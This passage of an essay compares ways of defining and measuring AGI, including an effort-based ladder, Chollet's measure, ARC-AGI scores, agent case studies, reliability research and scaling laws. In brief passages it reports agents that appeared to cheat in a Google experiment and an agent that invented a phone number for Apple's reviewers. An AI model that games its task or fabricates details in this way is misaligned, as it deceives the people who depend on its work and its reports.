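where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth. Simple worlds therefore dominate the total.

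Nobody can calculate K in general, so no model has an exact score, but the ranking would differ from the ladder's. A current language model would get no credit for being easy to instruct. It would get very little for knowing contract law, because any environment that contains contract law takes a very long program to specify. A simple learning algorithm that slowly masters thousands of tiny abstract games might outscore it. People who want to know whether computers can take on their work would learn almost nothing from this ranking, though the definition has the advantage of not using humans as the standard.

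François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is closer to the ladder, because it also measures a cost. Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected that skill at a task says little about intelligence when developers can buy the skill with enough data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His full formula is long, but it has roughly this form:

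intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it gets to practice on. Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations differ from the ones it has prepared for. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to sort letters with 95% accuracy, one after 50 examples and the other after 50,000. They have the same skill, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

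The ladder ranks a pretrained model high because someone at the company can adapt it in an afternoon. Chollet's measure counts the model's training data against it, since that data includes more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. The difference is sharper for AlphaZero, which needed very little human effort to learn chess but played tens of millions of games against itself, far more than any grandmaster has played. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test how efficiently a system learns from experience, using only basic ideas, such as objects and counting, that nearly everyone learns early in life.

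The hours of human work are a better guide than Chollet's measure to how many existing jobs a company could automate next year, because the amount of data used to train the model doesn't matter to the company. Chollet's measure is more informative for research at the edge of human knowledge, where there may not be many examples to train on. Many hopes and fears about AGI concern this kind of research, which the ladder covers poorly.

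Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, sort systems by performance and breadth. The performance levels are Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), Competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. A separate scale describes how much autonomy people give the system. *AGI Defined*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the Google researchers considered the large multimodal models of the time "emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says they rated current systems "Competent" narrow AI. The two labels are compatible because Morris and her colleagues rated chatbots such as ChatGPT Emerging across tasks in general, and the best language models Competent on a few tasks, such as short essays and simple code.

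Models have improved much since then. For programming and mathematics, a leading model of 2026 belongs well above Competent. Whether it is Competent overall depends on which tasks are on the list and how much weight learning new skills gets, which Morris and her colleagues include. They also say that a system's potential should count, even if nobody has deployed it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can establish potential without deployment, because a test environment can't reproduce the messy complexity of real work. The ladder is more cautious than the levels on this point, because a method gets credit for a task only when somebody has used it to do the task.

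Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in a 2025 paper on how to characterize AI agents, also treat generality as a matter of degree. They distinguish it from autonomy, the complexity of an agent's goals, and efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings). A robotaxi would rank high on autonomy and low on generality, and a chatbot that only answers questions would be the reverse. The ladder doesn't measure these other properties, so it might put a model that drafts a refund on the same rung as one that pays it out, if both take an hour to set up.

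*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, is the most precise about where AGI lies. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of results on human ability tests and which divides intelligence into broad abilities. The test covers ten domains worth 10 points each, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. Between the two models, the mathematics score rose from 4 points to the full 10, and the reasoning score rose from 0 to 7. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

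A score of 57% doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 is a little over halfway to AGI, because the total depends on how one combines the domains. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights hide the kind of failure that matters. A system could score 90% on processing speed, earn 9 points for it, and be unable to retain anything from one session to the next. Reynolds doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. Multiplying the ten domain scores instead of adding them wouldn't be wrong either, and it would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

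The score does pick up progress that the ladder misses, because E can fall a long way within a single rung. The score more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the 2024 version of the ladder puts both on the same rung, unless the training that taught models to reason counts as a new one.

### Whether "general" means anything

All of these scales assume that a mind can be more or less general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, deny that even people are general in any meaningful way. They argue that researchers define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the example of it, which is circular. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing, and people fail to notice how much lies outside that range. Even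 Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is good only compared with other people, since it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him easily.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The disagreement is partly about the budget B, which Hassabis and Musk treat as unlimited and Goldfeder and colleagues treat as finite. With an unlimited budget, a 1948 computer with enough memory would also be general.

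The chess example is weaker than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. It shows that human skill at chess has a low ceiling, but millions of people learn to play reasonably well even though evolution never prepared anyone for chess, which is some evidence of breadth. They also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning algorithm does better than any other on average across all possible problems. The theorem gives every problem equal weight, however random, whereas the problems people care about tend to share structure. Pretraining works because what a model learns from one text helps with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help, but point out that tasks can also compete for a model's capacity and make it worse at each.

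They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. The definition depends on which tasks count as useful, and they leave that open.

*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) starts from a similar view of people but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It replies to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who associate intelligence with doing more with less, through compression and analogy. The paper argues that human experts, such as surgeons and chess champions, mostly do more with more, using a vast store of specialized knowledge that transfers poorly to other fields. If that counts as intelligence in people, it should count in machines, so on this view AGI may already be emerging as a growing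 collection of specialisms.

The effort measure holds up fairly well against the argument from specialization, because it ranks methods and doesn't require any one system to be good at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof of what specialists can do. AlphaFold was made with deep learning, which is general in the ladder's sense because people have also used it to make specialists in speech, chess and photographs. But if developers have to train a model separately for law, surgery and plumbing, the customer sees a single system that needs little work, while the developers have a new project for every trade. Whether such a system is on a high rung depends on whether the developers' hours count as effort.

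Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make an objection that is harder to avoid. They describe AGI as highly contested and identify six traps that talk of it makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. Another is presuming that the goal is value-neutral. A third is "generality debt", in which people rely on a system's generality to put off decisions they ought to make. The company's manager does this on a small scale by asking a model to find complaints without having decided what counts as a complaint.

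The effort measure gives "general" a definite meaning, and one could test it by timing people as they set up a sample of jobs with different methods. But the choice of tasks and their weights depends on values. A hospital, a bank and a parent of young children would draw up very different lists. They would still agree on the order of the rungs, because E never rises from one rung to the next and no choice of weights can reverse that. But they could disagree about how large each step was and how much work remains above the top rung. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet" is about the remaining work, so the parent might accept it while the bank does not.

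## Have reasoning models and agents added a rung since 2024?

Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder ends with models that follow instructions. In September 2024, the month their book came out, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model. Developers use reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model to work through a problem in many steps before it answers. Over the next two years, companies also built agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a code editor to act over many steps. Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have given either development a rung of its own. But each earlier rung removed something people used to supply, so one can judge the newer methods by the same standard.

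### Learning from problems with checkable answers

InstructGPT's training depended on contractors who ranked the model's responses. This works poorly for hard mathematics, because a contractor who can't solve a problem can't easily tell which of two long solutions is right. But when the correct answer is already known, a short program can check whether the final answers in millions of solutions match it. Programmers can check code similarly by running tests on it.

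OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own method in January 2025, when it released a rival model called R1. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave a pretrained model problems with known answers. The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem, and a program gave each solution a reward r, mainly for a correct final answer. The training algorithm then compared each solution i with the rest of its group:

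Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If A was positive, the algorithm made the steps in that solution more likely, and if A was negative, less likely. Suppose two of eight solutions are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for the right solutions and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves only some of the time.

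R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps, although DeepSeek had not given it examples of this. It also sometimes switched languages mid-solution, so DeepSeek first fine-tuned the released model, R1, on some readable solutions.

With this method, developers no longer have to supply a worked solution to every problem. Users used to get better answers by splitting a hard problem into steps or showing the model an example of careful working, but reasoning models make much of that unnecessary. The effort saved depends heavily on the task. The manager with the letters would gain almost nothing, because telling a complaint from an order doesn't take much reasoning.

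R1-Zero also doesn't fit the ladder well. Narayanan and Kapoor say that each step rests on the ones below it, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, without instruction tuning. An accurate drawing would show instruction tuning and reasoning as separate branches from pretrained models. The branches would join at R1, because DeepSeek had to add something like instruction tuning to make it pleasant to use.

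### Agents and the port of Bun

An agent needs a harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, such as to open a file or run a test, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. *Thinking, searching, and acting*, a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes these three activities as the basis of the new models. Searching compensates for a model's weights staying fixed while the world changes, and acting lets the model affect the world and observe the results.

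Agents need to solve self-contained problems and judge how hard they are, but they also need to choose a good plan and break it into manageable pieces. Interconnects' *A taxonomy for next-generation reasoning models* treats these planning abilities as separate from the first two.

On every earlier rung, the company needed either ordinary software to take in the letters and send them to the right desks, or a person to paste each letter into a chatbot. An agent can open the mailbox, look up the customer's order, file the letter and draft a reply, so the manager no longer has to commission that software or copy text back and forth. This saving is large and applies to much office work.

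The best evidence that agents deserve a rung comes from programming. In July 2026, one engineer supervising about 50 agent workflows ported Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to another programming language. The port covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days. A programmer translating 1,000 lines a day, which would be very fast, would need more than two years of working days, or over 4,000 hours. If the engineer worked ten hours a day, the port took about 110 hours of human effort. That figure leaves out any time people spent preparing the workflows and repairing the code, but this would have to be thousands of hours to cancel the saving. The port is consistent with measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, which show models completing longer and longer tasks.

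But Bun was an unusually convenient case, because the existing program defined exactly what the new one should do and the agents could run its tests to find their mistakes. Anthropic owns Bun and sells coding agents, so the port was not an independent test. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe a similar project at Cloudflare, where an engineer used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for websites. The first announcement claimed 94% coverage of the original for $1,100 in fees. Later analyses found persistent security weaknesses and stressed how much the project relied on tests and infrastructure that people had already built.

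### Where the human work went

Developers now put a lot of effort into building simulated workplaces, called training environments, where models can practice. To train an agent to handle refunds, they might build a mock shop with invented customers and orders, and write a program that checks whether each customer got the right amount. *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*, a technical blog post, has a section headed "Environments Are the New Datasets". The comparison is apt, because if every new kind of work needs its own environment, developers are doing for the customer what the clerks did when they labelled letters for each new task.

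Whether this counts against a new rung depends on how well the practice transfers. If training on refunds, travel bookings and bug fixes also makes an agent better at insurance claims, the method is general, and the developers' hours are spread over many tasks. If it doesn't, the work has only moved from the customer to the developer, whose time the ladder's definition leaves out. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that people did not see how important good environments were until developers found that these helped models use more computing power, and that there may be other bottlenecks nobody has hit yet.

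Some practice also has to happen in the real world, as it did for self-driving cars. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarizes Narayanan's view that agents that book travel need real-world practice too, and customers may not want an agent to practice by booking their holidays.

Some of the work has moved into prompts. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. It gave the cost as $916.92, for 2.6 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*. Halfway through Google's post, they found a statement that the prompt had ended up "many thousands of lines" long. The harness gave different agents specialized roles. One agent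 looked for cheating, and Google had added it after agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run. Google did not report how many attempts it took to write the prompt, or whether anyone had restarted or repaired anything during the successful run.

The agents may have copied some of the operating system too. Small operating systems are common undergraduate projects, and many are online. Google mentioned this possibility but reported no comparison with existing code, and it did not release the prompt, code or logs. Kapoor and Narayanan add that even without direct copying, patterns from the training data could make an operating system easier to write than a new kind of program.

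A prompt of several thousand lines is not very different from a program, with Google's agents as the compiler. If writing the prompt took a skilled engineer two months, those two months count toward E, the hours of human work needed for the task. Agents used this way can still save a lot of effort, as compilers did. But Narayanan and Kapoor didn't give compilers a rung, so it would be consistent for them to leave out agents that need this much instruction.

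In the same article, they do concede that Google's experiment adds to mounting evidence that agents can make progress on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods, with little or no human help and without getting stuck. Systems on earlier rungs did not do this. Kapoor and colleagues recall that in early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in one part of the video game *Pokémon Red* for nearly 80 hours.

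### Chollet's missing rungs and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, described a different ladder in a workshop talk, *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI* (2023). It has five stages of abstraction, which he illustrated with addition. At the first stage, a system stores single facts, such as that two plus two is four. At the second, it has a table of such facts, perhaps with a few mistakes. At the third, it has a procedure that adds any two numbers. At the fourth, it can write such a procedure for itself from examples, and at the fifth it needs very few examples. Chollet identified the fifth stage with AGI.

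Chollet placed the language models of 2023 mostly at the second stage. He thought that fixing their hallucinations and brittleness would take them to the third, but that the fourth would require a "massive jump" from fetching programs to writing them. He considered neural networks good at perception and intuition, but thought reasoning needed an explicit search through possible programs. Such a search is difficult because there are so many possibilities. The winning entry in an early competition on his puzzles tried combinations of up to four operations from a list of 142. There are more than 400 million ordered sequences of four, and each additional operation multiplies the number by 142. He proposed using neural networks to guide the search toward promising programs.

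The puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, were meant to detect this jump. A solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, usually three, and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the cost limit set by ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle.

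| Test | Released | Early score for AI | Later score for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 5–10% (language models, 2023) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | low single digits | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, Standard harness) |

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but used harder puzzles. At least two people had solved each one within two attempts. A model passed 80% less than a year after the benchmark's release.

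Chollet described o3 at the time as a form of program search guided by deep learning, with the programs written in natural language. If so, he was right about what was missing but less right about how developers would supply it, since reasoning models are still neural networks that predict the next piece of text, and developers used reinforcement learning to train them to search. Agents supply another part of what he wanted. He had pointed out that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and an agent that can run a line of code gets them all right.

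His textbook, Deep Learning with Python, still argues that language models don't really pick up new skills from a few examples, but instead retrieve and reapply functions memorized in training. This is hard to reconcile with near-perfect scores on hidden puzzles, unless the developers' training data included so many similar puzzles that few of the hidden ones were new. Kapoor and colleagues make this objection to benchmarks in general, arguing that any task precise enough to test automatically is also precise enough to train on, and that some testing platforms are now also used for training.

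ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something for which it has no instructions at all. It consists of small turn-based games on colored grids. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, then use this knowledge on later, harder levels. People can solve all the games. As ARC Prize first described the scoring, a level's score is roughly

(actions a person needed / actions the agent needed)²

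with a cap for agents that do better than the person. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person took 50 gets 25% for that level, so trying everything at random earns almost nothing. Mowshowitz, in *AI #161 Part 1*, his newsletter for the week of the launch, repeated a description of ARC-AGI-3 as "the only unsaturated agentic AI benchmark".

Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models. Astra could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the person, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that it failed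 more than a third of the games.

These features manage context, the text that a model can take into account at one time. In a long game, the record of past moves becomes too large to fit, so the harness has to summarize or drop some of it. A player who forgets that the blue square opens the door has to use extra actions to rediscover it. The difference between the two scores therefore probably comes from remembering what Astra had already worked out.

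The Next Web's (2026) headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is too strong, because the best score on the neutral harness also roughly doubled in six weeks, which must be due to the model. It is also unclear why it should matter for the ladder whether the model or the harness provides the memory, since a user who gets both together saves the same amount of work either way.

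For the ladder, it matters whether the same harness works on other kinds of tasks. If OpenAI's context features also help with legal research and bookkeeping, they are as general as the model, and 99.9% is the more informative figure for a customer. If engineers would have to redesign them for each kind of work, 62.7% is a better guide. A fair test would give Astra long tasks unrelated to games, using the Provider Adapter harness unchanged. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

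All of these scores are also limited as measures of learning. Unlike Chollet's own formula, ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions within a game, not the practice the model got during training. A person who solves the first level in 20 moves may never have played anything like it, while a model may have spent the equivalent of centuries on games with similar rules.

### Open-world evaluations and reliability

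Kapoor and colleagues want to supplement benchmarks with "open-world evaluations," which give an agent one or a few long tasks in a real setting. People may step in when the agent meets an incidental obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, and researchers then read the logs to see what it did. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can underestimate agents as well as overestimate them, since nobody can afford to run a $20,000 task hundreds of times. It cost roughly that much when Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude build a compiler.

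In their first experiment, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple app for breathing exercises and publish it in Apple's App Store. They cared less about the code than about how the agent handled the certificates, forms, privacy policy and review. The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes, for about $25, and Apple approved it ten days later. The total cost was about $1,000, almost all of it spent on checking the app's status every five minutes, as the team had set the agent to do.

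The agent made two notable mistakes. It couldn't find login details that the team had already given it, so a person had to help, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The finished app also has a sound switch that doesn't work. Kapoor and colleagues still considered the result close enough to full automation that they warned Apple four weeks before publishing. The team had spent about eight hours setting up the agent, but somebody submitting a thousand apps would need to do that only once, which comes to about half a minute per app. That is a large fall in E for a task that involves much more than code.

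A single success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are hard to reproduce and unsuitable for comparing models. Their group also studies how reliably agents perform. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made tools fail at random to see whether the agents recovered.

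Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose quickly but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Models handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when somebody reworded the request. In 2023, Chollet claimed that for every question a language model answers correctly, there is an equivalent wording on which it fails. Rabanser and colleagues found a milder problem, since the newest models had improved modestly at handling rewording. Models have also become better at estimating how likely they are to be right overall, but on GAIA they haven't become better at telling which of their answers are wrong, and some recent ones are worse.

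Part of the flat trend may come from how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a proportion p of its attempts, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always fails gets a consistency score of 1, as does one that always succeeds. An agent whose success rate improves from 10% to 50% drops from 0.64 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure reliability separately from capability, and a user can plan around an agent that always fails. But a model that begins to succeed at tasks it could never do before will look less consistent for a while, even though most users would prefer it. They also used only one harness for each benchmark, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest how much a different harness might change the scores.

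The App Store experiment shows how little work it can take to get a task done once, while the reliability study addresses how much more a company needs before it can leave the agent unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They think coding assistants spread despite their faults because a programmer reviews the code before using it. An autonomous customer service agent has nobody to catch a wrong refund before it is paid, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations on the airline tasks.

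### What would come next

Agents built on reasoning models probably add a rung by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition, because they have cut the effort needed for a large class of tasks. These are mostly tasks that somebody can specify clearly and check easily, as with Bun. Much of the saving disappears when checking is slow or a mistake has serious consequences. Narayanan seems to expect the number of tasks that are easy to specify and check to keep growing. *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (Mounk and Narayanan) discusses what the economy will look like once AI has automated every task that people can specify precisely.

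Narayanan's recent work focuses less on which method comes next. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told an audience of machine learning researchers that his framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI research puts too much effort into automating human labor and too little into helping people do better work. The ladder shares some of this bias. A tool that helps a doctor make better diagnoses in the same hours saves no effort, unless one also counts the improvement in the diagnoses.

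Other researchers' favorite candidate for the next rung is continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from its work after release. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and doubted that anyone would solve it within a few years. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

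Continual learning would easily pass the ladder's test, because users would no longer have to give a model the same help repeatedly. The manager could correct the agent once about a polite complaint, as she would a new clerk, and expect it to remember.

It would also make agents harder to test. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, points out that many methods for evaluating and controlling models assume a single model that doesn't change. Rabanser and colleagues could run each task five times because they had the same model each time. If an agent learned from every customer, two companies that bought it on the same day would soon have different agents, and testing one would become less and less useful for predicting how the other behaves.

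## How do critics read the same history?

Asking whether agents add a rung, or whether continual learning will be the next one, assumes that computing has advanced in steps. Many people read the same history differently. Some see a single curve of growing computing power. Others expect a threshold above the present rungs, beyond which a machine could suddenly do far more than any machine below it. Still others doubt that adding rungs leads to AGI at all, an objection that predates most of the rungs.

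### One curve of computing power

The best-known argument for the curve is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He finds the same pattern in four fields. Researchers first build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps until progress levels off. Then somebody overtakes them with a simpler method and far more computing power.

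In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, helped by programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-built models of words and the vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning has since replaced much of the hand-built work that remained. In computer vision, researchers stopped designing features and let networks learn them. Sutton attributes this pattern to researchers planning as if their computing power will stay constant, even though the cost of computation falls enormously over a period only slightly longer than a typical project.

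Narayanan and Kapoor give much the same account, in which people have to supply less and less. But Sutton cares about why people could supply less, so he sees Deep Blue differently. On the ladder, its chess chips belong near the bottom because nobody could use them for anything else. Sutton counts the machine as an early victory for search, which he considers one of the two methods, along with learning, that keep improving with more computing power.

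On this reading, deep learning, pretraining and instruction tuning are one method at different sizes. All three use backpropagation to adjust a network's weights and reduce a measure of error. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, and instruction tuning is a little more training on the same network. The rungs are then only the points at which people noticed that the method had become good enough for something new.

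Scaling laws are the best evidence for the curve. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network used in the GPT models, with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured the loss L, the average of −log p over the text, where p is again the probability of the correct next piece. When they divided the computing power C in the best way between a larger model and longer training, the loss followed

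L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The design of the network hardly mattered by comparison, since changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect.

Kaplan and colleagues were wrong about how to use additional computing power. For ten times the computing power, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the mistake to a training schedule that Kaplan and colleagues had kept the same for every run, which understated how well short runs could do. To test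 their own advice, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher, an earlier model. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training text, and it did better on a wide range of tasks.

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted needed correcting too. Their fitting program had stopped too early, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered when they reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure. Their refitted version is

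L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. The first term is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can predict text completely. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of having a finite amount of training.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.97. Ten times as many parameters and tokens would take about 100 times the computing power and lower the loss to about 1.89. That removes more than half of the avoidable loss (the last two terms) but only about 4% of the total. Chinchilla assigns the correct next token a probability of 13.9% on (geometric) average, compared with 15.2% for the larger model and 16.2% for a perfect predictor.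 The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same diminishing returns, with each doubling of model or dataset size lowering the loss by only a few percent.

The formula doesn't show whether going from 13.9% to 15.2% would enable a model to check a contract or make no difference to anyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to infer models' abilities from computing power in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of Situational Awareness (June 2024). He estimated that computing power for training grew by half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms added another half. He also included "unhobbling", his word for techniques such as instruction tuning, tools and step-by-step working, which let people use abilities that a model already has.

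GPT-4 was 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude above GPT-2 on this combined measure, and Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high school student. He expected roughly five more orders of magnitude, and more unhobbling, by the end of 2027. On that basis, he thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would by then be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

His yearly rates give four orders of magnitude in four years, so his best guess of five requires something to grow faster than its trend. The jump from computing power to ability is a bigger problem. If one treats his factor of 100,000 as an increase in computing power, the formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives a 44% fall in loss. The refitted formula, starting from Chinchilla, gives about 7%, because the loss there is already close to its floor. Kaplan and colleagues did warn that their trend would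 have to flatten eventually. Neither percentage shows what jobs a model could do, so the forecast rests on the comparison with school ages, which nobody has measured.

Still, people who predicted that progress would slow have often been wrong about particular tests. When researchers released MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5%. Its creators thought that making models bigger would be an impractical way to solve it and that new algorithms would probably be needed. By mid-2022 the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was above 90%. Aschenbrenner expected models to master GPQA, a set of science questions written by experts, within a generation or two. When he wrote this, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% and experts in the relevant field scored about 80%. Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

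Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that the rungs are still there, in the category Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling. The model that reached 50% on MATH worked through each problem step by step and took a majority vote among 64 attempts, so its developers did more than make it bigger. Aschenbrenner also cites the InstructGPT result, in which tuning was worth more than a hundredfold increase in size. But he can convert a rung into orders of magnitude this way only after someone has invented it, and his forecast depended on methods that didn't exist yet. In Situational Awareness, he concedes that developers were running out of internet text, that repeating it more than about 16 times is nearly useless, and that progress would level off without something new.

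Aschenbrenner guessed quite well what the next advance would be. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their own errors, and OpenAI released a preview of o1 three months later. He also expected models to learn to use a computer and to work on one project for a long time, and agents now do both. Models still mostly lack long-term memory, which was also on his list of missing abilities.

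Making models larger helped less on its own. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, and by the company's own figures it solved 36.7% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, up from 9.3% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, solved 87.3%. Developers kept using more computing power, and they got the biggest gains by using it differently. That fits Sutton's essay well, since reasoning models combine learning with something like search, but it fits less well with the idea that everything since 2012 has been one method made larger.

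Sutton doesn't hold that idea either. He agrees with Aschenbrenner about the past but with the skeptics about language models. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models are a dead end because they learn to imitate people instead of learning from their own experience. This argument has a basis in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", where he wanted agents that can "discover like we can", not ones that contain what people have discovered.

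Aschenbrenner's version has the advantage of a deadline. As of October 2026, about 15 months remain, and no company claims to have a model that can fully do an AI researcher's work. If the present expansion doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years of his essay, he thinks it could be a long way off, because spending on computers can't keep growing much faster than the economy.

### A threshold somewhere above

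Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Yet in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that generality "admits of degrees". That is at odds with the "binary notion of AI" that Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

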